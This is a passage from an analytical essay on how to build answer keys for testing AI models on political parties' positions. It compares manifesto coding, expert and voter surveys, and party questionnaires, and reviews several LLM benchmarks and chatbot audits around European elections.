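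Their main evidence is the length of the documents. About 15% of the manifestos had fewer than 56 statements, too few to fill every category. Across the whole dataset, the correlation between a manifesto's length and its number of empty categories was −0.85. The correlation was still −0.51 among manifestos of more than 560 statements, enough to mention every category ten times. This counts against the possible objection that parties with more to say write longer manifestos, which would make length itself a sign of what a party cares about. In a statistical model, length and the share of text that fitted no category together accounted for 74% of the variation in the number of empty categories.

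The gaps also vary by country. Japanese manifestos left 70.4% of the categories empty and American ones 34.9%. Some categories fit some countries poorly. A country with little immigration and no long-established minorities may have no debate about multiculturalism, so its parties' silence does not put them on either side. A tester who scored silence as neutrality or opposition would therefore be inventing many of the answers, especially for parties with short programmes. It is safer to leave the question out, as MÖVE did when a party had given no position. But the test then covers only what parties chose to talk about, which probably makes it easier, because these are also the positions that journalists report and that appear most in models' training data.

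Vague statements are harder to deal with than missing ones. If the Harbour Party promised "homes that everyone can afford", its manifesto would mention housing, but readers still couldn't tell whether the party wanted a rent cap. A reader who knew the party might fill in the answer, and the key would then record the reader's opinion of the party. The Project has a category called "Economic Goals" for general economic statements that fit nothing more specific, and coders give some other statements no category. For example, a coder gave no category to the sentence "We have cut Income Tax for over 26 million people" in a British manifesto.

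Some parties share a manifesto. Germany's Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party, the CSU, publish a joint programme for federal elections, which leaves out some points they disagree on. In 2017 the CSU wanted an annual limit on the number of refugees. The joint programme did not contain one, so the CSU put it in a separate programme for Bavaria. An AI that attributed the limit to the CSU would be right, but an answer key based only on the joint programme would not include it.

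A large party can also go without a new programme. The US Republicans adopted none in 2020. Their national committee resolved instead to keep supporting President Trump's agenda, and the 2016 platform remained in place, including its criticism of "the current" president, which the party had aimed at Barack Obama. A tester must then use the old platform as it stands, treat the president's own statements as the party's programme, or do without a manifesto-based answer key for one of the two main US parties, and all three options are poor. The second is arguably legitimate because a party body had endorsed the president's agenda, but the tester would still have to decide which of his many statements belonged to it.

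### AI tests that use this key

Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, tested what models know about manifestos without giving them the text. They asked seven models the same 100 questions, which covered ten of the Project's categories and four large parties from each of two elections, Japan's in 2021 and South Korea's in 2020. In 80 of the questions, the model had to say how much one party emphasised one issue. The correct answer depended on the issue's share of the manifesto, with four options ranging from "not really addressed" (under 1%) through two middle options (1–5% and 5–10%) to "a core priority" (over 10%). In the other 20, the model had to name which of a country's four parties emphasised an issue most and which least.

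| Task | Models correct | Best constant reply |
|---|---|---|
| Name the party that emphasised the issue most | 58.1% | 22.2% |
| Name the party that emphasised it least | 48.3% | 27.8% |
| Give one party's level exactly | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Give one party's level to within one step | 58.8% | 80.7% |

The models ranked parties well, but a program that always gave the lowest level would have placed them more accurately. In some failures, the models said they did not know, as they had been instructed to do rather than guess. Claude Sonnet did so on 54.2% of the questions about single parties. Leaving out all such replies would raise the models' accuracy only to about 26%. The main problem was that their answers were too high. They put an issue in the top two levels 72.2% of the time, when only 33.7% of the correct answers were there.

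Attia and Chudziak suggest this is because people often write that one party cares more about welfare than another, but rarely write what percentage of a manifesto deals with it. Models could therefore learn the order without the amounts. When the researchers put the correct levels in the prompt, accuracy rose to 95.6%, which shows that the models could use the scale.

The answer key may be part of the problem, though. With 56 categories, the average category gets less than 2% of a manifesto, and a party could sincerely call defence a core priority after giving it 4% of the text. That answer would be two levels off the key. Attia and Chudziak acknowledge that a model might hold a correct belief and fail to translate it into their four levels. Ranking avoids this problem because it needs no cut-off points.

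The answer key records only salience, or how much a party wrote about each topic. A model can therefore correctly name the party most concerned with market regulation without knowing the details of what that party proposed. The "Economic Goals" category takes only the statements that fit nowhere else, so a party with a detailed economic programme scores low on it. The name suggests the opposite, and the models confidently called the category a core priority for those parties. Attia and Chudziak excluded it from their main results.

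Li and Fang set a different task, in which the model sees a sentence from a manifesto and must choose the same category as the human coder. Their benchmark has 150,000 sentences from 513 manifestos in 32 languages. Four inexpensive models chose the right category for 21.1% to 34.3% of the sentences. On a subset of 30,000 sentences, four stronger models scored 30.9% to 48.4%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest. Always giving the same category would have scored at most 3.3%, because Li and Fang deliberately included many examples of rare categories. The categories are grouped into seven broad domains, such as the economy or external relations, and the models were better at choosing the right domain. The four stronger models did so for 53.1% to 65.4% of the sentences.

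A score of 48.4% falls between the two human results from the 2012 experiment, in which coders matched the master version on 47% and 60% of statements. An AI that gave the master's answer every time would therefore have scored only 47% and 60% against those coders. The texts and the mix of categories were different, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the shortfall from 100% may come from the answer key. ManifestoBERTa, a smaller model that the Project had trained on its own coded sentences, scored 51.9% on another part of the benchmark, where the best of the inexpensive models scored 33.7%. It presumably learned some of the coders' habits, which a general model has no way to learn.

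More capable models do not always follow those habits better. The most common mistake for all eight models was to label statements against economic growth as environmental protection. In three of the four model families, the stronger model made this mistake more often than the cheaper one, in over 60% of cases. Many readers would probably make it too, since arguments against growth are often about the environment.

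*Using Generative AI to Calculate Party Positions* (Caliskan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the remaining test, in which five models, all now several generations old, coded 84 manifestos from Germany, Britain and the United States. The researchers gave each model the full list of categories and one statement at a time, 140,432 in all, then calculated the standard left–right index from the models' codes. In the 2024 preprint, ChatGPT 3.5's scores had the highest correlation with the Project's, at 0.86. But the models placed parties on both sides too close to the centre.

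Caliskan and colleagues report that the models rated manifestos as 73.64% less extreme than they were, which overstates the effect. The figure comes from regressions that predict the Project's score from the model's. The average slope was about 1.74, so a 10-point difference between two manifestos on a model's scale went with a difference of about 17.4 points on the Project's. The models' scores would therefore need stretching by 74% to match the Project's, which means they were about 42% too moderate. The paper's highest figure, 113.1%, is impossible as a reduction because nothing can be more than 100% less extreme than it was.

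Some of the remaining moderation may come from the index rather than from how the models understood the parties. Caliskan and colleagues note that the models, which saw each statement without the ones before it, often returned no category when a sentence made little sense alone. If those statements stayed in the total, they moved the score towards the centre, as neutral text does. They would not have affected the log ratio, so calculating it from the same codes would show how much of the shift towards the centre was real.

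## Placement by experts and by voters

Political scientists who follow a party can often say where it stands on an issue its manifesto doesn't cover, and researchers use expert surveys to collect these judgments as numbers. An outsider's opinion can be evidence of a party's view, but on all the theories of group belief, from the summative account to Lackey's, it plays no part in determining what that view is.

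### How the Chapel Hill survey works

The Chapel Hill Expert Survey is the main survey of this kind in Europe, with a time series from 1999 to 2024. Rovny, Polk and colleagues (2025) describe the latest wave in *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe*. Between October and December 2024, 609 political scientists placed 279 parties in 31 countries.

The organisers of the Chapel Hill Expert Surveys look for academics who have published on a country's parties or on European integration there, and leave out graduate students, party officials and journalists. About 43% of the 632 experts contacted for the 2006 wave replied, according to *Reliability and Validity of the 2002 and 2006 Chapel Hill Expert Surveys* (Hooghe, Bakker and colleagues, 2010).

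The 2006 questionnaire defined the economic left as parties that want government to play an active role in the economy, and the economic right as parties that want privatisation, lower taxes, less regulation and a leaner welfare state. Experts placed each party between 0 (extreme left) and 10 (extreme right), with 5 as the centre. Other scales run between two policies, such as one from 0 (strongly favours improving public services) to 10 (strongly favours reducing taxes). A party that wants both would presumably end up near the middle, next to parties with moderate views, so a tester cannot safely treat a 5 as "neutral".

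A party's score is the mean of the experts' answers. The organisers invite experts to skip questions they can't answer and parties they don't know, so the panels are small. In 2006 an average of 8.3 experts answered the core questions, and the scores for Latvia's nine parties came from four people, the minimum for including a country. The 2024 wave had just under 20 experts per country. The *2024 BES Expert Survey* (Schmitt, Evans and colleagues, 2024), part of the British Election Study, had 137 respondents.

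### What experts can add

Several of the survey's organisers defend the method in *Crossvalidating data on party positioning on European integration* (Marks, Hooghe and colleagues, 2007), arguing that experts can draw on what party leaders do as well as what they say, and on the opinions of factions that an official programme leaves out. For instance, an expert on the fictional Harbour Party could weigh its headquarters' support for rent caps against how its legislators voted on them.

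Experts can also judge positions that a party has reason not to publish. In 2024 the survey added a question about the courts, on which a party scores 0 if it wants judges to be independent and 10 if it wants the government to be able to influence them. Few parties would campaign for government influence over the judiciary, even if they favored it.

But expert surveys fail where experts don't know the answer. In 2002 the organisers asked experts which of eight European issues divided each party internally, and dropped the question from the next wave because the answers were unreliable. Hooghe and colleagues warn that surveys are so simple and cheap that researchers are tempted to ask too much.

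### Whether experts judge the same thing

Ian Budge, who argued that a manifesto's emphases reveal the party's position, doubted that experts could judge that position equally well. Whitefield, Vachudova and colleagues (2006) summarise the objections from his *Validating Party Policy Placements* (2001) in *Do expert surveys produce consistent estimates of party stances on European integration?* Experts asked the same question may interpret it differently. One might have the party's leaders in mind, and another its activists or voters. Some might go by speeches and others by votes in parliament, and they might be thinking of different years or different parts of the party's ideology. The mean of their answers would then not measure any one position.

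The wording of the Chapel Hill questions deals with some of this. They specify the party leadership, so an expert who answers for the members has misread the question. They also separate economic ideology from views on personal freedom and traditional authority, although the general left–right question still combines the two.

They also name a year, but this is a weaker safeguard. Experts answered the questions about 2006 in the summer of 2007, and Marks and colleagues concede that later events can distort judgments about the past.

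Budge's objection about intentions and behaviour is mostly unanswered. Experts receive no instruction to disregard what the party did. The organisers consider it a strength that the scores can include behaviour as well as intentions, but they accept that nobody can then use the scores to test whether parties act on their preferences. It also means a tester has no clear definition of the party's view. If a party promised lower taxes and then raised them, an expert's score of 6 might be a compromise between the promise and the record. An AI that accurately described either the promise or the record would then not match the answer key.

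If experts were judging different things, their answers should vary widely. Hooghe and colleagues measured this with the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between one expert's answer and the panel's mean. In 2006 it averaged about 1 point on the 0–10 scale for general left–right position and 1.2 points for economic position. For the importance of European integration to a party, the standard deviation was 23% of the scale's length, more than twice the left–right figure. Experts are therefore a better source for a party's position than for how much an issue matters to it. They agreed most about large parties and parties with extreme positions, and less about a party's position on Europe when the party was divided over it.

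These figures reduce Budge's worry but do not remove it, because experts would agree just as closely if they all mixed promises and conduct in similar proportions.

### When experts split

Experts can disagree little on average and still be deeply split over one party. In *When Experts Disagree*, Lindstädt, Proksch and Slapin (2018) compare two parties whose mean scores in the Chapel Hill survey were both right of centre on the economy. Experts agreed that Poland's Civic Platform was a centre-right party. For France's National Front, now called National Rally, most answers were around 2–3 or 8–10. The mean fell between the two groups, where the fewest experts had placed the party.

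Well-informed people can split in this way. Lindstädt and colleagues suggest that most experts see a far-right populist party's economic policies as right-wing, while others notice the subsidies and state intervention and call the policies left-wing. They think neither reading is wrong.

The invented answers below show what happens to the key. The median is the middle answer, and the mode is the most common one.

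| Panel | Nine experts' answers | Mean | Median | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United | 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Split | 2, 2, 3, 3, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Split, after one expert moves from 9 to 3 | 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 8, 9, 9, 9 | 5.3 | 3 | 3 and 9 |

If the mean is the answer key, an AI that placed the second party at 6 would get full marks for an answer that none of the nine experts gave.

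The mean also pulls extreme parties towards the centre. If a party stands at 10, the top of the scale, an expert who misplaces it can only place it too low. Lindstädt and colleagues simulated 100 parties with known positions and panels of 5 to 20 imperfect experts. The mean was biased however many experts took part, while the median recovered the true relationship almost perfectly. When some of the experts saw some extreme parties in mirror image, as in the French case, all three measures did worse, the mean most of all.

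They recommend using the median or the mode, or at least checking whether the choice matters. It probably doesn't for most parties, since Hooghe and colleagues found that a method less sensitive to outlying answers gave scores that correlated with the simple means at 0.97 to 0.99. But in the Chapel Hill waves from 1999 to 2010, replacing the mean with the median or mode changed the order of at least two parties in 20% to 50% of countries, depending on the wave and the scale.

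Lindstädt and colleagues also re-ran an earlier study, which had found that voters notice the same party shifts on Europe as experts do. The estimated effect fell to 57% of its original size when they replaced the mean of the experts' answers with the median, and to 41% with the mode. They resampled the answers for the median and mode but not for the original mean, and the added noise may explain some of the fall.

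However, the median doesn't settle a real split among the experts. In the last row of the table, it moves from 8 to 3 if one expert changes their answer. The simulation avoids this problem by defining the majority's view as the truth. For a party like the National Front, a tester would do better to drop the question or accept answers from both groups of experts, which is possible because the survey's organisers publish each expert's answers.

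### Checking how experts use the scale

Two experts can agree about a party and still score it differently. One might reserve scores above 8 for parties that would abolish the welfare state, while the other gives a 9 to any party that wants large tax cuts.

Anchoring vignettes are a check on this. Researchers write short descriptions of imaginary parties and ask every expert to place them on the same scale as the real ones. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so differences in the answers show how each expert uses the scale. A standard model, known as Aldrich–McKelvey scaling, treats an expert's answer as:

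Answer = α + β × true position + error

α is how far the expert shifts every party to one side, and β is how much the expert stretches or squeezes the distances between parties. Suppose one expert places three imaginary parties at 2, 5 and 8, and another places them at 4, 6 and 8. If the first expert's scale is the reference, the second has an α of about 2.67 and a β of about 0.67. A real party that the second expert puts at 7 would be at 6.5 on the first expert's scale.

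In *A Global Scale of Economic Left–Right Party Positions*, De la Cerda, Bakker and colleagues (2026) applied vignettes and this kind of scaling to economic placements from Europe, Latin America, Australia, Israel, Canada and the United States. The corrected scores correlated with the raw ones at 0.992, but some parties moved noticeably, and the discrepancies were larger between regions than within them. Raw scores are probably adequate for testing an AI on parties from one country, but corrected scores are better for asking it to compare Brazilian parties with German ones.

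Vignettes cannot reveal an expert's dislike of a particular party, because the imaginary parties have no name or history to dislike.

### Experts' politics and shared errors

Kenneth Benoit and Michael Laver looked for that kind of bias in left–right placements of 387 parties in 47 countries. According to Hooghe and colleagues, they found only seven parties that unsympathetic experts scored as significantly more extreme than neutral or sympathetic experts did. Chance alone could easily produce seven such results among so many parties, but all seven were populist-right or conservative-national, which looks less like chance.

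The comparison also depends on experts having different political sympathies. If hardly any academics sympathise with the radical right, academics as a whole could exaggerate how extreme it is without any gap appearing between sympathetic and unsympathetic experts.

Hiring more experts would not help with an error that they all share. Whitefield and colleagues explain this with a standard formula. If *s* is the standard deviation of the experts' answers, *n* the number of independent experts and *b* their shared bias, then:

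Mean squared error = *s*²/*n* + *b*²

With *s* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, nine experts give a typical error (the square root of this figure) of 0.60 points. A hundred experts would reduce it only to 0.51. Lindstädt and colleagues therefore object to Benoit and Laver's method of calculating a margin of error from the number of experts. A large panel makes a researcher surer of what experts think on average, but the experts may still be wrong about the party. In *How and why party position estimates from manifestos, expert, and party elite surveys diverge*, Ecker, Jenny and colleagues (2021) likewise conclude that disagreement among experts matters more than their number.

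Comparing separate expert surveys of the same parties can show how much of the error is random. Whitefield and colleagues compared two surveys of post-communist Europe, where parties should have been hard for experts to place because many were small, new and apt to change position. One was the Chapel Hill survey of 2002–03, and Robert Rohrschneider and Stephen Whitefield ran the other several months later. The surveys had 57 parties from nine countries in common, but only five experts answered both.

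The two panels' scores correlated at 0.96 for European political integration, 0.87 for both the European market and general left–right position, and 0.86 for economic policy. On political integration the scores also matched in absolute terms, so neither panel consistently rated parties as more pro-European than the other did. Two panels averaging nine or ten experts would be very unlikely to agree this closely if their answers were mostly noise.

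But a prejudice shared by the whole profession would appear in both surveys. The most likely one is a habit of judging parties by their family, such as assuming that a socialist party is left-wing on everything. Whitefield and colleagues think this habit matters less in post-communist countries, where party families are less cohesive. Hooghe and colleagues call a shared bias on European integration possible but implausible. That seems reasonable for that issue, but the seven parties in Benoit and Laver's data are a reason for more caution about how far to the right experts place radical right parties.

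### Asking voters instead

Voters can place parties on the same kind of scale, with less information than experts but in far greater numbers. Marks and colleagues used the 1999 European election survey, in which 13,549 people in 15 countries answered questions about European unification. Respondents placed their national parties on a scale from 1 (unification "has already gone too far") to 10 (it "should be pushed further").

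With about 900 respondents per country, random error almost disappears, so the main concern is misconceptions that respondents share. Marks and colleagues compared placements from different sources. Voters' placements matched the pattern common to all the sources less closely than experts' did, with a loading of 0.73 for voters and 0.99 for experts (1 would be a perfect match).

Marks and colleagues summarised the voters' answers with an interpolated median, which also takes account of how many people chose the median answer and how many chose lower ones:

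Interpolated median = *M* − 0.5 + (0.5*N* − *n*₁)/*n*₂

*M* is the ordinary median, *N* the number of answers, *n*₁ the number below *M* and *n*₂ the number equal to it. If 45 of 100 voters place a party below 6, 20 place it at 6 and 35 place it higher, the ordinary median is 6 and the interpolated median is 5.75. The interpolated median keeps some detail that a whole-number median loses, and extreme answers affect it less than they affect the mean.

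The Chapel Hill Expert Survey's Bluesky account (2025) reposted a comparison of British voters and experts that uses a scale from −100 (very left) to +100 (very right).

| Party | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | −55 | −59 |
| Labour | −36 | −24 |
| Liberal Democrats | −23 | −23 |
| Conservatives | +51 | +53 |
| Reform UK | +69 | +85 |

Experts and the public put the parties in the same order. The largest gap between their placements, 16 points for Reform UK, would be 0.8 points on a 0–10 scale. Experts placed Labour and the Liberal Democrats almost level, while the public saw Labour as clearly further left. An AI that called the two parties equally left-wing would therefore be nearly right by the experts' placements and 13 points out by the public's. The figures cannot show which group is right about Reform UK, because experts may know its programme better than the public does,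 or they may dislike it more.

Voters' placements are the natural answer key if the AI has to say what the public thinks a party stands for. As a record of the party's actual position, they have little advantage over experts' placements beyond the larger number of respondents.

### Knowing a party's reputation

Experts and voters both describe how a party looks from outside, so an AI can match their placements by knowing the party's reputation. That knowledge is often useful. If an extreme party publishes a moderate manifesto, an AI that still calls it extreme will probably match the experts. But if the party has actually become more moderate, an AI that places it correctly before the experts do will lose points.

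In *Cross-temporal and cross-national comparisons of party left-right positions*, McDonald, Mendes and Kim (2006) examined three older expert surveys and found that experts' left–right scores barely changed over time and added little to what a party's family already indicated. Manifesto scores, by contrast, showed systematic movement for a third of the parties they analysed.

The Chapel Hill data suggest that this criticism is too harsh, at least for more specific scales. Experts recorded the Green parties moving from mild opposition to European integration in the 1980s to mild support in 2006. They also distinguish between parties in the same family. Rovny and colleagues report that, among radical-right parties, experts place Spain's Vox and Germany's AfD on the economic right but France's National Rally vaguely left of centre.

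Rovny and colleagues also note that researchers who estimate party positions with language models still use the Chapel Hill scores as their standard check. Anyone can download those scores, so a model's training data may include them. Newly collected placements would reduce that risk, but a model could still do well on them by recognising a party's family. To see how much this contributes, a tester can calculate the score a program would get by giving every party its family's average position. An AI's score is evidence of knowledge about individual parties only if it beats that baseline.

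## Parties' own answers to questionnaires

Besides descriptions of a party by experts and voters, a tester can use the party's own answers to questions. The makers of voting advice applications ask every party the same questions before an election. *Voting Advice Applications* (Garzia, Marschall and colleagues, 2026), the introduction to a journal issue on these tools, cites a 2025 census that found them in more than 80 countries. The Dutch StemWijzer grew from 6,500 users in 1998 to over 9 million in 2023, and people used Germany's Wahl-O-Mat about 26 million times during the 2025 federal campaign.

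Parties' answers to questionnaires can be used as an answer key almost as they are. A statement is usually one sentence with one proposal, parties choose their answers from a short fixed list, and all parties respond to the same statements. Checking an AI's reply against a recorded "disagree" takes no interpretation, unlike checking it against a manifesto. A questionnaire also covers issues that a manifesto skips. For example, the 2025 Wahl-O-Mat asked every party about legal limits on rents for new leases, whether or not the party's programme mentioned them.

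### Three ways to fill in the answers

Parties give their own answers to the statements in the Wahl-O-Mat. A team of political scientists, educators, statisticians and young voters writes the statements with Germany's civic education agencies. The parties receive the statements in advance and can add a short explanation to each answer.

EU and I, a questionnaire for European Parliament elections, relies more on researchers. They look for each party's position in its programme and public statements, choose one of five options from "completely disagree" to "completely agree", and record the passage that supports their choice. They also invite the party to fill in the questionnaire and compare its answers with their own, but the researchers make the final decision.

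EUvox, a tool for the 2014 European elections, placed parties using the Delphi method. Several experts independently place each party and write down their reasons. They then read the group's anonymous answers and reasons and answer again, repeating this until they converge or reach the last round. Kostas Gemenis, who traced the errors in the Greek manifesto data, has argued for this method because parties can manipulate their own answers and a lone coder can misread a document. An expert who has missed a recent party decision can learn of it from a colleague's reasons, which an ordinary expert survey doesn't allow. But experts may also go along with the majority without being persuaded, and more rounds won't correct an error they all share.

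The three methods could easily give the fictional Harbour Party different answers on rent caps. Its headquarters would answer "agree" in a Wahl-O-Mat. Researchers using EU and I's method would find nothing on rent caps in the party's manifesto and would have to search interviews or rely on the party's reply. Delphi experts who knew how its legislators had voted might settle on "neutral" or "disagree".

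### Whether parties answer honestly

A party that knows millions of voters will see how well it matches them has a reason to answer tactically. The Wahl-O-Mat's scoring makes "neutral" particularly tempting, because it earns half a point from every user who takes a side. Let *a*, *d* and *n* be the shares of users who agree, disagree and are neutral on a statement. The average number of points a party earns is then:

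- for "agree": *a* + *n*/2
- for "disagree": *d* + *n*/2
- for "neutral": *n* + (*a* + *d*)/2, which equals 1/2 + *n*/2

"Neutral" scores highest whenever neither side has a majority. If 45% of users agree, 35% disagree and 20% are neutral, "agree" scores 0.55 points, "disagree" 0.45 and "neutral" 0.60.

Answering "neutral" helps a party only up to a point, because the tool ranks parties against one another. A party that was neutral on everything would match most users moderately well but would be the best match for very few. Parties seem to use this tactic sparingly, since only 12.8% of the answers in the MÖVE key are "neutral". But that figure covers 64 parties, many of them tiny, so a large party could still be hedging on its most awkward issues. The figure also doesn't show whether a party gives the popular answer instead of its real one. Detecting that requires other evidence, such as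 the party's past decisions. Heise's *Bundestag election* describes German tools that compare voters with parties on those decisions instead.

The main defence of self-reported answers is that the party has authorised them, which on Pettit's theory makes them the party's own view. Even a tactical answer is a public commitment, and an AI that repeats it tells voters accurately what the party told them. This defence is convincing for a test of publicly documented positions, which is how MÖVE is presented. It is weaker when a user wants to know what the party will do in office. The outsiders behind EU and I or EUvox have an advantage there because they can overrule an evasive answer.

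The part of the party that authorised the answers also matters. Ten of the eleven elections in GermanPartiesQA were state elections, in which a party's state branch answers for itself. Batzner and colleagues nevertheless compared these answers with those of models playing members of the federal parliament.

### What "neutral" can mean

A party may answer "neutral" because it is divided, has not discussed the issue, wants a compromise, or supports the proposal only under certain conditions. The answer key records all of these as "neutral". In 2025, for instance, the CDU was neutral on whether the law should restrict strikes in critical infrastructure. An AI that replied "the CDU would accept some restrictions" might describe the party's position accurately, but a tester would probably classify the reply as "agree" and mark it wrong.

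The explanations that parties add can often resolve this, so a tester should keep them with the answers. The five answer options in EU and I also help a little, because a party with reservations can choose "tend to agree".

### The choice of statements and the passing of time

Atkinson and Saproza note that Gemenis has criticised voting advice applications because whoever writes the questionnaire decides in advance which issues are important. If the editors leave out a party's main concern, an AI could score well on 38 statements and still have no information about that concern.

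The wording can also make answers easier to guess. Of the first 22 statements in the 2025 Wahl-O-Mat, eight ask whether something should *continue*, such as military support for Ukraine. A model that knows which parties were in government could get many of these right by assuming that those parties support current policy. Short statements also leave out details. If a party wants a rent cap for only five years, neither "agree" nor "disagree" is quite right. In interviews in the journal issue, Dutch local politicians broadly supported adding clarifications and explanations of current policy to the statements.

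Answers also go out of date. The 2025 Wahl-O-Mat asked whether Germany should keep its "debt brake", the constitutional limit on government borrowing. The CDU campaigned on keeping it, but less than a month after the election voted to exempt defence spending above 1% of GDP. MÖVE's prompt gives the model only the year, which covers both the February campaign and the March vote. A tester can avoid this by putting the election date in the prompt.

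Some parties do not reply at all. Researchers who code documents can still identify a party's position if it has written about the issue, and Delphi experts can estimate the position even if it hasn't. A tester who relies on self-reported answers has to drop the item, so the test can't penalize an AI for inventing positions for parties that didn't reply.

### Three benchmarks and three ways to score "neutral"

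GermanPartiesQA records a model's refusals and balanced replies as "neutral". It scores answers as the Wahl-O-Mat does, so a refusal gets half a point when compared with any party that took a side. In the version published in October 2025, Batzner and colleagues conclude that the six models had limited ability to state party positions accurately, particularly those of centrist parties.

The Bundesdruckerei, Germany's federal printing company, built MÖVE to help public authorities choose models. MÖVE requires an exact match, so a model that never replies "neutral" can score at most 87.2%. The best score was 67.1%, so no model was right on more than 77% of the items where a party took a side. Dalerci and colleagues also found that the small European models had a median accuracy of 31.2%, compared with 47.5% for always replying "agree". Medium-sized and large European models reached about 58.7%.

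In an older test, reported in *Investigating LLMs as Voting Assistants via Contextual Augmentation*, Chalkidis (2024) asked two open models from December 2023 how leading parties in Germany, France, Italy and Spain, and the European parties they belong to, would answer the 30 statements in the EU and I questionnaire. Mixtral, the larger model, was right 82% of the time and Mistral 76%. Chalkidis wrote the opening words of each reply, which kept the models from refusing.

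This test reduced the five options to agreement and disagreement, which leaves no place for the middle one. The published percentages imply that the scoring left out some of the 30 statements. Mixtral scored 66.7%, 81.0% and 90.5% for the European People's Party, the main centre-right group, in different versions of the test. These scores correspond to 14, 17 and 19 correct answers out of 21, and no whole number out of 30 gives 81.0%. If the other nine statements had counted, the lowest score could have been anywhere from 47% to 77%. For Spain's Socialists, the number of scored statements changes from 27 to 26 between versions, so the scoring probably left out some of the model's own middle answers as well.

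An invented example shows how much these rules matter. A party has taken a side on eight statements and is neutral on two. One AI always takes a side and is right on six of the eight. A more cautious AI is right on four of the eight and replies "neutral" to the other six statements.

| Scoring rule | AI that always takes a side | Cautious AI |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 60% | 60% |
| Half credit for near misses | 70% | 80% |
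| Drop an item if either answer is neutral | 75% | 100% |

The 82% in the EU and I test and the 67.1% in MÖVE are therefore not comparable, also because MÖVE includes many obscure parties.

Both GermanPartiesQA and the EU and I test found that models were least accurate for parties near the political centre. Without extra information, Mixtral scored 96.4% for the German Greens but 69.0% for the CDU. This is probably because a model can predict a Green party's answers from its ideology, while a centre-right party's answers depend more on compromises that the model needs information about.

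Chalkidis also gave the models the passage that EU and I's researchers had recorded for each answer. Both models then reached about 91% accuracy. Mixtral made about half as many errors as before, and none on the CDU, so missing knowledge explains about half of its earlier errors. The remaining errors may be the model's, but some passages may not support the answer in the key. Web search raised Mixtral's average by only about 3 points, but it could correct outdated answers. Mixtral first replied that the CDU tended to oppose gender quotas, then changed its answer after finding articles about the party's plans for a quota.

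### Chatbots at election time

Two AI tools, wahl.chat and WAHLWEISE, offered to explain party positions before the German election of February 2025. Both searched party manifestos for relevant passages and used a language model to answer from them. In *A Cautionary Tale About “Neutrally” Informative AI Tools*, Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025) asked both tools where five parties stood on the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements, and treated the parties' own answers as correct. They asked each question in two ways, once with "neutral" as an option and once asking only whether the party agreed or not.

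Wahl.chat's answers differed from the party's own answer in 25% of cases, but were the opposite in only 5.5%. It would have scored about 85% with the Wahl-O-Mat's half credit for answers that differ but aren't opposites. Some errors were serious. For example, it inferred that the liberal FDP might oppose new heating systems that run entirely on fossil fuels, when the party had said it would allow them.

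Other differences arose because the tool and the key used different sources. When asked whether the Greens wanted to abolish higher EU tariffs on Chinese electric cars, wahl.chat once inferred that they probably didn't. Two days later it replied that its material contained no explicit position. The later reply may well be accurate about the manifesto, even though the party had answered the Wahl-O-Mat. Michel Schimpf, who launched wahl.chat, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, that the team designed it to say when it could not find an answer. TU Dortmund University announced that the tools' answers sometimes deviated from party programmes, but the 25% figure measures deviation from the questionnaire.

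WAHLWEISE matched the key in only 46% of cases. Dormuth and colleagues counted its refusals and its replies that it lacked context as "neutral". It blocked the statement on abortion for every party, for example, and each block would have counted as correct if the party was neutral. When the question no longer offered "neutral", the tool's answer changed from "agree" or "neutral" to "disagree" for 99 of the 190 combinations of party and statement. The new wording explains part of this, since "no" is a correct reply to "Does the party agree or not?" if the party is neutral. But WAHLWEISE also cast doubt on the Social Democrats' support for military aid to Ukraine, which was explicit in both their manifesto and their Wahl-O-Mat answer.

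The Dutch data protection authority tested chatbots' voting recommendations before the election of October 2025. It gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament, and compared the chatbots' advice with that of StemWijzer and another voting tool, Kieskompas. *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) reports that the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases, and that one chatbot did so in more than 80%. If every profile had suited its own party best, these two parties would have come first in about 13% of cases, because there were 15 parties with equal numbers of profiles. The chatbots almost never recommended the Christian Democratic CDA, even when a profile matched its views exactly.

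The answer key here is a recommendation, so a chatbot could fail by misjudging the parties' positions or by matching them badly to the voter. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, thought that chatbots pick a safe choice on the user's side of the spectrum and fail to distinguish parties with similar views. Atkinson and Saproza found something similar in Germany when they tested Gemini against expert placements. The model hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW. The neglect of smaller parties is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to the Dutch questionnaires.

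In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) made more use of the explanations that parties attach to their answers. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash passages based on explanations from the Wahl-O-Mat and StemWijzer, and asked them to state each party's position in free text. Three other models then judged whether the replies were faithful to the passage, impartial, and as certain as the evidence allowed. On the German data, the average score was 97% with a clear passage. It fell to 86% when the researchers removed the passage, 85% when they made it vague, and 80% when they added a contradictory one.

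Once the passage is removed, the model should answer that its material doesn't settle the question, even though the party's "agree" is still on record. This tests whether the model invents positions, which a benchmark that drops missing answers cannot do.

In another version, the researchers replaced the passage with the position of an ideologically distant party, so a model that reported the party's real position would lose marks. Scores stayed within one percentage point of the 97%. The models almost always repeated what the passage said. Voters want this when a chatbot has found the right document, but it also means the chatbot will misstate the party's position if it has the wrong one.

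## What politicians say and how they vote

Headquarters staff usually answer questionnaires sent to a party. Its legislators and candidates also leave records in the opinions they give researchers in confidence, their public statements, and their votes. These records come from individuals, so a tester has to combine them into one position for the party.

### Answers given in confidence

Politicians can disagree with their party more safely in an anonymous survey than on television. The Comparative Candidates Survey has put a shared set of questions to parliamentary candidates in many countries since 2005. The simplest way to get a party's position from such a survey is to average its candidates' answers, but this gives a candidate with no chance of winning as much weight as the party leader. On Lackey's theory, many of the candidates shouldn't count, because they don't run the party.

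Many politicians never reply to surveys. Suppose 12 of a party's 40 legislators answer a question, with an average of 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the other 28 would have averaged 6. The true average is 5.4, but researchers couldn't tell that from the 12 answers. The political scientist Jennifer vanHeerde-Hudson notes that sceptics argue that response rates are low and that, unlike in opinion polls, the resulting bias is unknown. If so, there is no simple way to correct for it.

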